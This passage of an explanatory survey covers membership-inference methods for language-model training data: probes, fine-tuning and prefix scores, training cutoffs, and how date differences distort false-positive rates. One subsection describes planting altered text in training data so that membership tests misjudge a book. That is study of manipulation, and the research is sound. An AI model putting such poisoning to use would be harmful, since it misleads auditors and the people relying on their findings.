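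The histogram thus largely records how common the document's words are, which anyone could compute without the model. This may explain why the correction raised the AUC for books from 0.57 to 0.86. It may also explain why the classifier did about equally well on models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, although larger models usually memorise more. None of this proves that the classifier relied on vocabulary. A blind classifier, which guesses from the text without querying the model, would have helped settle the question, but Meeus and colleagues did not run one. The restriction on publication years makes a difference in vocabulary less likely for the books, but they applied no similar restriction to the papers.

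### Probes and neurons

Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes these numbers as its features.

In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a probe without any known members of the original model's training data. They collect texts published after the model's release, or have ChatGPT write similar ones, and fine-tune a copy of the model on a random half, which makes that half members of the copy's training data. They then train the probe to distinguish the two halves using the copy's activations, and the auditor applies it to the original model's activations on the candidate text. Both halves come from the same period, so the probe can't learn to separate them by date.

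This method assumes that a text the copy was just fine-tuned on leaves the same kind of trace as a text that appeared once among billions of others in the original model's training data. The results suggest that this holds only in part. On WikiMIA, the probe had an AUC of 0.70 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.68 for OPT-6.7B, a few points above the best simple score. On ArxivMIA, the team's own benchmark of old and new paper abstracts, its AUC was 0.57 to 0.60.

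In both benchmarks, the members are older than the non-members, so the difference in date may affect the AUCs even though it did not affect the probe's training. Liu and colleagues also tested a small model that other researchers had trained on data with two sets of test questions deliberately mixed in. The members and non-members in this test came from the same datasets, and the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.52. The questions had appeared in the training data only once or twice, which makes detection hard for any method.

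In an experiment on ArxivMIA, the probe did best with only 200 training examples, and more made it slightly worse. Its performance also depended on the type of text it was trained on. A probe trained on Wikipedia passages had an AUC of 0.52 on paper abstracts, compared with 0.57 for one trained on abstracts.

*Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2025) uses individual neurons instead. The method needs a reference set of 100 members and 100 non-members. A neuron counts as active on a text if its output is above 1. A neuron that is active on members more than 1.5 times as often as on non-members is called a "member neuron", and one with the reverse pattern is called a "non-member neuron". The method then selects the ten layers where member neurons most outnumber non-member neurons. A candidate text's score is the average share of member neurons that it activates in those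 layers, divided by the same average for non-member neurons.

On WikiMIA, this method had AUCs of 0.76 and 0.72 for the same two models, and on ArxivMIA it had 0.57 and 0.59. The main results, AUCs between 0.92 and 0.997, come from a new benchmark of news articles from August 2017. Tang and colleagues made the non-members by altering articles from that same month, so that members and non-members would not differ in date. They translated the articles into French and back, replaced 15% of the tokens with another model's guesses, or had a model rewrite the text.

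That removes the difference in date but introduces another, because the members are human writing and the non-members are partly or wholly machine-written. If the reference texts differ in the same way, the method can learn to recognise machine rewriting. The scores were highest for the rewritten articles, and Liu and colleagues' probe also jumped to about 0.90 there. We can't tell from these figures how well the method detects training data, because the main results don't include a blind classifier. The much lower AUCs on real abstracts are probably a better guide.

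Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) added that check in *From Representation to Readout*, comparing each probe with a blind classifier that uses word frequencies and surface statistics. They also retrained each probe on shuffled labels, which should bring its performance down to chance. They counted a probe as informative only if it beat the blind classifier and its shuffled-label version stayed near 0.5.

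The test on Qwen2-7B, an open model, used WikiMIA-2024-Hard, a later version of WikiMIA that still separates members from non-members by date. The best probe had an AUC of 0.78, well above the blind classifier. For Tulu3, another open model, members came from two datasets used in the later stages of its training, and non-members were held-out texts. Probes near the model's output reached AUCs of only 0.553 and 0.605.

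Beating a blind classifier is a sensible minimum, but the Qwen2 result may still depend on when the texts were written. A language model's activations represent the meaning of a text in far more detail than word frequencies do, so a probe might recognise later texts that a word-frequency classifier would miss. A stronger check would be to train the same probe on a model whose training ended before either half of the benchmark was written. Neither half could have been in that model's training data, so any success would have to come from differences between the texts themselves.

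Dai and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they controlled membership. They randomly divided competition mathematics problems into members and non-members, fine-tuned a model on the members, and trained a probe on samples of 32 problems from each group. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.30 to 0.55 across the layers, which was not clearly better than its AUC on the model before fine-tuning. The loss alone gave an AUC of 0.61.

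## Fine-tuning or prompting the model with unseen text

Most of the classifiers above need known members. An auditor who has only post-cutoff text can instead fine-tune the model briefly on that text or put it in the prompt, and then measure how the model's predictions for the candidate change.

### Fine-tuning on later text

Zhang and colleagues, who choose their threshold for the highest accuracy, call their method Fine-tuned Score Deviation (FSD). They expect a little extra training on later text to help the model more with other unseen text than with text it has already learned. The steps are:

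1. Collect a small set of post-cutoff texts from the candidate's domain. For an old Wikipedia page about an event, that means pages about recent events.
2. Compute a membership score S for the candidate, such as the loss score or Min-K%.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the later texts. The usual tool is LoRA, which leaves the model's own parameters alone and trains small matrices added to them.
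4. Compute S again with the fine-tuned copy and subtract:

FSD(x) = S(x; original model) − S(x; fine-tuned copy)

Suppose an unseen article's loss score rises from −3.0 to −2.4, while a member's rises from −2.8 to −2.7. Their FSD scores are −0.6 and −0.1. The two texts started only 0.2 apart and are now 0.5 apart, with the member still higher. (The original paper uses perplexity, which runs the other way, so there a large FSD indicates a non-member.)

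None of these steps requires a known member. As with a trained classifier, the auditor has to set the threshold using other post-cutoff texts that were not used to fine-tune the copy. The auditor also needs permission to fine-tune the model and access to the fine-tuned copy's token probabilities.

On WikiMIA, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 231 of the later pages and tested on 599 members and 558 other non-members. With OPT-6.7B, fine-tuning raised the AUC of Min-K% from 0.62 to 0.91. With LLaMA-7B, it raised the AUC of perplexity from 0.64 to 0.92 and its TPR at an FPR of 5% from 9% to 41%. As few as 100 fine-tuning texts were enough for an AUC of 0.91.

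The gain was much smaller on a random split of the Pile, where the average AUC of perplexity over 20 subsets rose from 0.503 to 0.625 with Pythia-6.9B.

### What the fine-tuned copy learns

On WikiMIA, the fine-tuning texts came from the same recent half as the test non-members. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on pages from 2023 makes that year's dates, names and events more probable, so the copy gets better at predicting other pages from 2023. Its predictions of an unseen page about 2014 would improve much less, so FSD could misclassify that page as a member. The Pile was split at random, which avoids this problem.

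Zhang and colleagues tested this by editing WikiMIA. The AUC of FSD with perplexity fell from 0.92 to 0.76 when they deleted the dates, and to 0.71 when they changed every year to 2023. They conclude that FSD works even when members and non-members do not differ, but their edits did not remove the difference. For example, one non-member describes an octagonal object detected over Montana in February 2023, and deleting the date does not remove the description of the event. However, changing a word also affects the model's predictions for the words after it, so some of the fall in AUC may be unrelated to dates.

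Another of their experiments is harder to square with the idea that fine-tuning simply helps unseen text more. Fine-tuning on members alone gave an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.92 for non-members alone, but combining the two sets gave only 0.68. If both sets helped unseen text more, the combination should not have done worse than either. The results make more sense if each set mainly helps texts like itself, so that the two effects cancel. (The 0.78 would then come from reading the score in the opposite direction.)

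The gain on the Pile also varied widely between subsets. Four of the 20 subsets accounted for about 60% of the total gain, and the other 16 gained only 0.06 on average. On one of the four, a collection of chat logs from the Ubuntu software community, the AUC rose from 0.282 to 0.767. A large random split should not produce an AUC as low as 0.282, so the two samples probably differed before any fine-tuning. On another, a book collection, the AUC rose from 0.528 to 0.885. If some of the fine-tuning passages came from the same books as the test non-members, the fine-tuned copy would have learned about those books, even though no passage appeared in both sets.

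*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test, on a benchmark that matches members and non-members by wording and, where dates are available, by date. Fine-tuning on non-members from the same domain lowered the average AUC of all four scores tested, by between 0.01 for perplexity and 0.08 for Min-K%. Fine-tuning on non-members from other domains lowered it by 0.03 to 0.06. The fine-tuning sets were small, roughly 10 to 100 texts per domain, which may have limited FSD. But 100 texts were enough on WikiMIA, where most of the benefit probably came from the difference in period between members and non-members.

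### Putting unseen text before the candidate

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, leave the model's parameters unchanged and put known non-members in front of the candidate instead. They suggest post-cutoff text as a source for this prefix. If P is the prefix and LL is the average log probability per token, the score is

ReCaLL(x) = LL(x | P) / LL(x)

Both numbers are negative, so the ratio equals the candidate's loss after the prefix divided by its loss without it. For example, an unseen article whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.7 scores 0.90, while a member whose loss stays at 2.0 scores 1.00.

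The reasoning resembles that behind FSD, since examples in a prompt can affect a model's predictions much as a short round of fine-tuning does. Xie and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text disturbs the model's confident predictions for memorised text more than its predictions for text that was already unfamiliar. They acknowledge that they have little theory to support this.

On WikiMIA, the average AUC across six models was 0.90 to 0.91, depending on text length, compared with about 0.75 for Min-K%++. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the team tried prefixes of one to 12 texts and reported the best result on the test data. On MIMIR, a benchmark that takes members and non-members from the same parts of the Pile, the averages were only 0.53 to 0.57.

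The choice of prefix helps explain the gap. Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of post-cutoff text as prefixes for WikiMIA. Wikipedia pages gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.87, research papers 0.72 to 0.73, and GitHub text 0.69 to 0.72, which is no better than Min-K%++. All three kinds were unseen, so to do well the prefix also had to resemble the test non-members. In another of their comparisons, a blind classifier reached 0.987 on WikiMIA, ahead of ReCaLL's 0.952.

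*Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025), a study of code models, found the same kind of resemblance. ReCaLL had an average AUC of 0.796 across eight models, compared with about 0.61 for perplexity. The 12 prefix snippets shared runs of four or more tokens with the test non-members but none with the members. The researchers suggest that the prefix made the non-members easier to predict because both came from the same later period. Prefixes from other repositories worked equally well on one model, but these were also recent, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of date. An update to the study kept the same models and pool of members but replaced the non-members with newer code. ReCaLL's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.679 with code from late 2025, and to 0.730 with code from 2026.

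### When a prefix helps the members

ReCaLL can also rate non-members as more likely training data than members. Its average AUC was 0.46 on OLMo-DETECT and 0.10 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. Shi and colleagues explain that these problems have such a rigid format that the prefix serves as a worked example, which improves the model's predictions for members instead of disrupting them.

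Using a ratio may make this worse. Suppose seeing the format lowers every problem's loss by 0.2. A member whose loss falls from 0.5 to 0.3 gets a score of 0.60, while a non-member whose loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8 gets 0.80. The member now looks less like a member because its loss was lower to begin with.

Reversing the score would turn an AUC of 0.10 into 0.90, but without known members in the same format, the auditor cannot tell that the score needs reversing.

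*Con-ReCall* (2024) brings known members back in a different way, by comparing the effects of two prefixes:

score(x) = [LL(x | non-member prefix) − γ · LL(x | member prefix)] / LL(x)

The number γ sets how much weight the member prefix gets, and setting it to zero gives ReCaLL. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) applies the same contrast to services that don't reveal token probabilities, by estimating the probability of each word. If the known members are old and the known non-members are recent, though, the two prefixes also differ in when their text was written.

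### Finding good prefixes without labels

Kim, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization*, object that ReCaLL's original tests took the prefix from the test set's own non-members, which an auditor would not have. Their method, EM-MIA, needs only a pool of texts whose status is unknown. It relies on their finding that non-members usually make better prefixes than members:

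1. Give every text in the pool a first membership score, usually with Min-K%++.
2. Provisionally label the higher-scoring half as members.
3. Use each text in turn as a ReCaLL prefix for the pool, and record how well the resulting scores match the provisional labels. This is the text's prefix score.
4. Treat texts with high prefix scores as likely non-members, update the labels and repeat.

The scores usually settle within four or five rounds. For a pool of 1,000 texts, the model must process a million pairs, but only once, because later rounds reuse the results. Splitting the pool in half also assumes that about half the texts are members, which may be far from true in a real dispute.

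EM-MIA scored above 0.96 on WikiMIA with every model tested. To test it on harder cases, Kim and colleagues used OLMo-7B checkpoints from different points in training. Members were texts used early in training, and non-members were texts used only later. The AUC was about 0.51 when they drew both at random, and between 0.97 and 1.00 when they picked members and non-members from clusters with clearly different content. Membership was defined the same way in both tests, so the difference in content must account for nearly all of the improvement.

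EM-MIA therefore seems to work mainly by sorting a pool into two groups of similar texts, then using the initial scores to choose which group to label as members. In one run on WikiMIA, the AUC fell almost to zero because the method separated the groups very well but swapped their labels. Kim and colleagues say it is hard to predict when this will happen. If a pool mixes old candidates with post-cutoff text, the method could easily split it by date. On OLMo-DETECT, where the groups are much more alike, EM-MIA had an average AUC of 0.57.

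On WikiMIA, Kim and colleagues found that ReCaLL had average AUCs of 0.24 to 0.44 with random member prefixes, so it tended to rank non-members above members. This is the expected result if old prefixes help the model predict old pages and recent prefixes help it predict recent ones.

### Measuring gradients without fine-tuning

In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise FSD for needing fine-tuning texts that closely match the candidate. FSD had an AUC of 0.52 when they fine-tuned on research papers and tested on WikiMIA, and 0.58 when they fine-tuned on WikiMIA and tested on research papers. On their version of MIMIR, its average was below that of plain perplexity for four of five models and equal to it for the fifth.

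Their alternative, GDS (gradient deviation scores), estimates how training on the candidate would change the model, without actually updating it. It attaches LoRA matrices to the model, runs the candidate through once, and computes the gradient for each matrix. Members should produce smaller gradients, as with the gradient norms described earlier, and those gradients should also be concentrated in fewer parameters. GDS summarises each gradient with eight numbers describing its size, how concentrated it is, and where in the matrix its largest entries lie. For LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers with seven matrices in each, this gives 1,792 features.

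A small neural network then learns to separate members from non-members using these features. GDS therefore avoids fine-tuning the language model but again needs known members. In the main experiments, this network trained on 30% of each benchmark, with labels for both members and non-members. When guesses from Min-K%++ replaced these labels, the AUC on WikiMIA with LLaMA-7B fell from 0.96 to 0.86, still a little above the 0.82 of Min-K%++ itself.

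With true labels, GDS beat FSD on WikiMIA for three of five models. With LLaMA-7B, its TPR at an FPR of 5% was 84%, twice that of FSD. But GDS results, too, depend on how well the member and non-member texts are matched. A classifier trained on research papers had an AUC of only 0.66 on WikiMIA, and one trained on WikiMIA had 0.68 on the papers. Deleting the years from WikiMIA lowered the AUC of GDS from 0.96 to 0.84.

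The MIMIR results are better on average, at roughly 0.70 to 0.76, but one is suspicious. GDS reached 0.95 with LLaMA-7B on DM Mathematics, a set of generated maths questions in the Pile. Meta's published list of LLaMA's training sources does not include that set, so the supposed members were probably not members. Perplexity had an AUC of 0.31 on the same questions, which suggests that the two groups differed in difficulty. The classifier may have learned only that difference.

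## Whether text written after the cutoff is really unseen

The supposed members in the DM Mathematics test were probably never in LLaMA's training data. An auditor who relies on later text can make the opposite mistake and treat a member as a non-member. A date after the cutoff is good evidence that a model hasn't seen a text only if the developer stated the right cutoff, the model hasn't changed since, and the text is as new as its date.

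### What the stated cutoff covers

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the documentation for a model released in June 2026, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". The auditor needs the training data cutoff, because the training data may include some text from after the reliable knowledge cutoff, but too little for the model to answer questions about that period reliably. For Fable 5 both dates are January 2026, so the auditor can use either. But for its current models, Anthropic gives a single date, June 2026, in its comparison table and refers readers to another site for the two separate cutoffs.

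OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a "knowledge cutoff" of April 30, 2026. An auditor can't tell from that phrase alone whether the date applies to every stage of training. OLMo 2 was trained in three stages, which Shi and colleagues describe in their paper on OLMo-DETECT. The first used mostly web pages, code and academic papers, the second added question-and-answer pages and selected maths problems, and the third used example conversations and preference data. If a cutoff describes only the web crawl for the first stage, the third stage could include text written months later.

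Some documents also give the period in which the developer collected its data. In a public summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) says its crawlers gathered text and images from March 2024 to July 2026. The company may not have trained the model on everything it crawled, so the training cutoff could be earlier than July 2026. But a cautious auditor would use only text written from August 2026 onwards as non-members.

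### Estimating the cutoff from the model

An auditor can partly check a stated date against the model's behaviour. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated an "effective cutoff" for each source, which is the date of the version that the model predicts best. For Wikipedia, they proceeded as follows:

1. Take 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages, and save each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
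2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, drop the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and average the rest.
4. Take the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

Pythia and two other model families trained on the Pile best predicted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's own Wikipedia copy, which its creators had weighted to count three times. RedPajama, an open model trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, best predicted versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023, many of them from web crawls. New crawls pick up many old pages, and deduplication software often misses copies with small differences. Cheng and colleagues found two copies of a page about the Qing dynasty that differed only in their footnote numbers. The developers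 of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's site, but the model still best predicted versions from around January 2020 because other sites had copied the pages.

The effective cutoff shows when most of a source's text was written, which may be long before the date of the last text the developer collected. An auditor who treated 2019 as RedPajama's cutoff and used Wikipedia pages from 2021 as non-members would have chosen text that was probably in the 2023 copy. An early effective cutoff is no reason to start collecting non-members sooner, and it matters more for choosing members of the right age. An effective cutoff later than the stated one would be a strong sign that the stated date is wrong.

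News articles come closer to what an auditor needs, since each has a publication date and most change little afterwards. Cheng and colleagues scored 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. Perplexity rose in early 2020, around the date of the last web crawl in the Pile. But the news was also suddenly full of the COVID-19 pandemic, which would have been hard for these models to predict even if their developers had stopped collecting text a little earlier or later. An auditor therefore can't tell from a rise in perplexity whether the training data ended or the news changed subject.

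### Updates and web search

Even a correct cutoff applies to only one version of a model. *Timing is Everything* (Fu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines membership separately for each version, or snapshot, of a model that its developer keeps updating. Under this definition, an article that the second update adds and the fourth removes is a member of only the second and third snapshots. Auditors therefore have to name the snapshot they tested.

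Auditors can more easily make sure they are testing the same model throughout an audit when its name includes a date, as in OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, an example given by Fu and colleagues. The default snapshot of GPT-6 Astra has an undated name, gpt-6-astra. If a developer replaced the model behind an undated name with one trained on newer text, some of the auditor's non-members could become members during the audit. Anthropic says in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that it is "constantly updating Claude's data", but it gives each model its own fixed date, such as August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that new data goes into new models rather than existing ones, though an outsider can't confirm this directly.

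A model can also reproduce later text that it never trained on if that text has been added to its context. The Claude Opus 5 system prompt, the instructions that come before a user's conversation, includes a notice about events after the training cutoff and an instruction to search for newer information when possible, in a passage Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Search is a serious problem for audits that use only generated text, like the method of Hallinan and colleagues. If the auditor supplies the opening of a later article and the service finds that article online, the continuation may match perfectly. The auditor should turn off search and use an interface that gives control over the whole prompt.

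### Old text in new documents

A document published after the cutoff can consist largely of text written before it. A newspaper article from 2026 may quote a 2019 speech at length, and a publisher may reissue a novel with a new introduction. Papers are a particular problem because a journal article that appears after the cutoff may have been online as a preprint for a year or more. Recently created Wikipedia pages may be about old subjects, as *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) points out about the later pages in its experiments.

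Duan and colleagues, who created MIMIR, measure the problem with n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a text of m words contains m − n + 1 of them. The overlap is the share of these that appear anywhere in the training data:

overlap = (number of the text's n-grams found in the training data) / (m − n + 1)

For example, "The council approved the new tram line on Monday" has nine words and therefore seven 3-grams. Suppose an older article in the training data contains the words "approved the new tram line" but nothing else from the sentence. Three of the seven 3-grams match, so the overlap is 43%. With 5-grams, only one of five matches, so the overlap is 20%. Matches on long n-grams mostly come from copying, whereas short n-grams also match on stock phrases.

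Some overlap with the training data is normal in text the model has never seen. Pile documents held out of training had an average 7-gram overlap of more than 30% for Wikipedia and 77% for the code site GitHub. The average was still 13.9% for Wikipedia pages created between August 2023 and January 2024, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia.

Benchmark builders use this measure to remove non-members that contain too much old text. MIMIR keeps a text if no more than 80% of its 13-grams appear in the training data. Shi and colleagues call this permissive and set the limit for OLMo-DETECT at 20%. A 200-word passage has 188 13-grams, so it could contain 162 consecutive words copied from a training document and still pass the 80% limit, compared with at most 49 under the 20% limit. After filtering, the average overlap in OLMo-DETECT was 5.31%, but no non-members were left in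 two of the domains Shi and colleagues had considered, arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code.

A strict filter also changes what kind of text is left. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with a 7-gram overlap of 20% or less, the AUC of the loss score on the largest Pythia model rose from 0.516 to 0.666 for Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 for medical papers. The AUC rose because the remaining non-members were less like the model's training data and so harder to predict. An auditor who filters the comparison texts this strictly without applying the same rule to the candidate will set the threshold too low.

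Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, but they can search the publisher's archive, the web and public text collections for earlier copies of a passage. This shows whether the passage is old but not whether the model trained on it.

### When a near-copy counts as a member

These filters treat a text with little overlap as a non-member. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this assumption by removing text from a training set and training the model again. They first trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 passages.

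They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages and trained a new model from scratch. It still completed about 40% of them. The team checked a random sample of these cases and found near-copies in the remaining training data every time. When they instead deleted any stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, a model trained on the rest completed only about 1%. Most of those were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

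The deleted passages were still in the training data in a slightly different form, so the 40% figure is not evidence that models often invent long passages that match real ones by chance. Whether the deleted passages count as members depends on the definition. A privacy auditor might count a lightly edited medical record as a member, while a developer who has promised to delete one particular file might not count an edited copy of it.

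No choice of n settles whether a text is really unseen. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts too recent to have been in the training data of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, including part of a *New York Times* article and a Google blog post. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and another family of open models on up to 2,000 altered copies of each text, made, for instance, by replacing some tokens with random ones or capitalizing letters at random. The altered copies shared no long runs of tokens with the original, but many of the models could complete the original after training on them. Even a model with half a billion parameters reproduced one text after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random.

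A later text that revises an older one may well be easier to predict because the model trained on the older version. A result from Duan and colleagues at first seems to contradict this. They replaced one token in known members with a random one and treated the results as non-members. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary non-members, the test flagged at most 0.1% of these near-copies. But the test scored the altered text, and a random token in the middle of a sentence is hard to predict, whereas a revision is normally clean prose.

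An audit report should therefore define membership before it gives any results. For most claims about copying, defining a member as "this text or a close version of it" is more realistic than requiring an exact match. Under that definition, the auditor should exclude texts written after the cutoff if close versions of them existed before it.

### Training data altered to mislead the test

A looser definition of membership doesn't protect the test from deliberate manipulation. In *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025), an attacker plants altered text in the training data so that membership tests give the wrong answer. To make a non-member look like a member, the attacker plants texts that affect the model much as the real text would but differ too much to count as copies. To hide a member, the attacker replaces it with a version that still counts as a copy but leaves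 a weaker trace.

The experiments used a Pythia model fine-tuned on a mixture of Wikipedia text and 500 passages from another dataset. When a text counted as a member if it shared seven consecutive tokens with anything in the training set, the attack lowered the AUC of the loss score from 0.587 to 0.252. When only exact copies counted as members, the AUC fell from 0.548 to 0.043, so the test nearly always ranked non-members above members. Definitions based on similar meaning or a few edits also gave AUCs below 0.5.

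Mangaokar and colleagues imagine an author who posts such text online before a crawl and later accuses the developer of training on the book itself. Post-cutoff text would not expose the trick, because the threshold would be correct for ordinary unseen books but the planted text would have raised this book's score. The researchers did not test the attack on a model's original training, where a few planted texts would be a far smaller share of the data.

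### Later text written by language models

An auditor who collects web text from 2026 will probably include some that a language model generated. That text can be entirely new and still get a high membership score, because language models tend to generate words that are also probable under other language models.

Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that under idealised conditions the best possible score is the same for detecting training data and for detecting machine-written text:

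Λ(x) = P_model(x) / P_human(x)

P_model is the probability the model gives a text x, and P_human is the probability of x among everything people write. In detecting machine-written text, the ratio of P_model to P_human is how much more likely the model is than a person to have produced x. The proof for membership uses an idealised model that has learned its training data perfectly, so P_model is the share of training texts that are copies of x. If there are a million training texts and a person would write x once in ten million attempts, we would expect 0.1 copies by chance. Finding one copy gives a ratio of 10, which favours the explanation that the developer included x deliberately.

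Koike and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't learn their training data perfectly and that most are trained on each text only about once, so they also compared existing methods. Methods that ranked high on one task tended to rank high on the other, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Binoculars, a method designed to detect machine-written text, did best on both.

Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, measured how machine-written text affects a membership test. They tested GPT-Neo, an open model trained on the Pile, with members and non-members from MIMIR, then replaced each non-member with a machine-written continuation of its first 30 tokens. On Wikipedia, the AUC of the loss score was 0.66 with human-written non-members. It fell to 0.24 when GPT-Neo wrote the continuations, 0.20 when Llama 3.1 wrote them and 0.39 when GPT-3.5 did. The test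 therefore usually ranked new machine-written text as more likely to be training data than text GPT-Neo had trained on, even when a different model had written it. The effect was weaker for research papers, where the AUC with GPT-3.5's continuations was still 0.61.

By contrast, the zlib score's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.62 with human non-members to between 0.65 and 0.96 with machine-written ones. Naseh and Mireshghallah suggest that dividing by compressed size may make the score more robust, but text length could also explain the result. The machine-written continuations stopped at 200 tokens, while MIMIR's texts can have up to 200 words, usually more than 200 tokens, and shorter texts tend to get less member-like zlib scores.

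These were raw continuations, so an article that someone drafted with a chatbot and then edited may score lower. But machine-written text may be closer to the training data of newer models than to GPT-Neo's. Anthropic says, for example, that Claude Sonnet 5.5's training data includes synthetic data generated by other models.

### Which way the threshold moves

If the comparison texts include some members, the threshold will usually be too strict. Suppose 50 of the newspaper's 1,000 later articles are reprints the model trained on, and the target FPR is 1%. If 20% of members score above the correct threshold, about ten reprints will join the nine or ten unseen articles above it. The tenth-highest score, which the newspaper uses as its threshold, is then too high, and the true FPR may be only about 0.5%. The newspaper is less likely to make a false accusation but will miss more members.

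Machine-written articles can have a larger effect. If 20 of the 1,000 outscored every article written by a person, they alone would set the threshold, and the test might miss even a clearly memorised candidate. With the zlib score, machine-written articles could instead fill places in the pool without ranking near the top, which would lower the threshold and increase false flags. Strict overlap filters also lower the threshold, as do changes in language that make later text harder to predict. Planted text doesn't change the threshold but raises the candidate's score, which also leads to false flags.

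An auditor can guard against most of these problems before scoring the candidate:

- **Dates:** Start from the latest date in any of the developer's documents and leave a gap of a few months. If texts from just after the stated cutoff score much higher than texts from a few months later, the developer may have gone on collecting.
- **Model version:** Record the full model name and the date of every query. Score the same small set of texts at the beginning and end of the audit, since a clear change in their scores would suggest that the model had changed.
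- **Old text:** Search for earlier versions of each comparison text and exclude reprints, preprints and long quotations. Check the candidate in the same way against text older than itself, and look for altered copies of it online.
- **Machine-written text:** Choose sources with named authors and a known policy on AI. Running a detector over the comparison texts is risky, because detectors and membership scores rely on similar signals. Removing whatever the detector flags could also remove the highest-scoring human texts and leave the threshold too low.

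## How differences in date are mistaken for membership

An auditor can make sure that the comparison texts are entirely new, written by people and unknown to the model, and still set the wrong threshold, because those texts are newer than the candidate. The candidate must date from before the training cutoff, or the model could not have trained on it, while the comparison texts must date from after the cutoff.

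| | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| **Older text** | Known members, such as old Wikipedia pages | Text the developer left out, which an outsider can't identify |
| **Newer text** | Impossible | Post-cutoff text |

The auditor must decide whether an old candidate text is a member or a non-member. This requires knowing how old non-members score, but the only known non-members are new. Since the known members are all old, a difference in scores between the two groups could come from training, age or both.

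Suppose a newspaper's known members have an average loss score of −2.4 and its later articles average −3.0. The gap of 0.6 has two parts:

gap = (old members − old non-members) + (old non-members − new non-members)

The difference in average score between members and old non-members is the effect of training, and the difference between old non-members and later articles is the effect of date. If old non-members average −3.0, the same as later articles, the whole gap between members and later articles comes from training. If they average −2.4, the same as members, the whole gap comes from date and the score doesn't detect membership. Both possibilities fit the auditor's data, and collecting more known members or more later articles wouldn't help to choose between them.

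*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld et al., 2026) compares the problem to a medical trial. Training on a text is the treatment, and the text's membership score is the outcome. Each text has two possible scores, one if the model trained on it and one if it didn't, and the effect of training is how much higher the first is than the second, on average. If a developer chose at random which texts to include, the difference between the average scores of members and non-members would estimate this effect. An audit of a finished model is closer to an observational study, where the treated patients may have differed from the others before treatment.

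Researchers can often adjust for such differences, but the standard methods require a condition called overlap:

0 < P(member | x) < 1

Every text must have had some chance of being a member and some chance of being a non-member, but a text written after the cutoff had no chance of being a member. This is like a trial that gave a drug to everyone over 60 and to nobody younger. Even and colleagues propose ways to correct for differences between members and non-members, but correcting for date requires a period that includes both.

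Unseen text from before the training cutoff may well score higher than text from after it. A model that trained on thousands of articles about the 2016 Olympics has learned the athletes' names and the usual phrases, so it will predict an unseen 2016 report on the Games fairly well. It has not trained on any coverage of events that happened after its training ended, so it will probably predict articles about them less well.

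### How far the error rate moves

The newspaper with 1,000 later articles used the tenth-highest score as its threshold, for an FPR of 1%. Suppose the scores of later articles follow a normal distribution, and those of old unseen articles follow the same distribution moved up by d standard deviations. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average later article, but only 2.33 − d above the average old one. The FPR for old articles is therefore

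FPR = 1 − Φ(2.33 − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The same calculation works for other targets:

| Target FPR | Old text scores half a standard deviation higher | Old text scores one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.8% |

If the newspaper tested 10,000 old articles that the model had never seen, it would expect to flag about 100 by mistake. With a shift of half a standard deviation it would flag about 340, and with a full standard deviation about 920. A stricter threshold reduces false flags but increases the ratio of the true error rate to the stated one. At a target of 0.1%, a shift of one standard deviation makes the true rate 18 times the stated rate.

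A larger pool of later articles makes the estimated false positive rate (FPR) for new articles more precise, but the FPR for old unseen articles stays at 3.4% or 9.2%. The rank-based p-value has the same problem, because an old unseen article is not exchangeable with the comparison texts.

This can make a flag much weaker evidence. Suppose 20% of members clear the threshold and the candidate had a 50% chance of being a member before the test. If the actual false positive rate is 1%, a flag raises that chance to about 95%. If the rate is 3.4%, a flag raises it to about 85%, and if the rate is 9.2%, to only about 68%.

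If old text scores lower than new text, the audit instead overestimates its false positive rate (FPR). A downward shift of half a standard deviation would cut the true FPR to about 0.24%, so the newspaper would make fewer false accusations but also miss more members.

### One model, two sets of non-members

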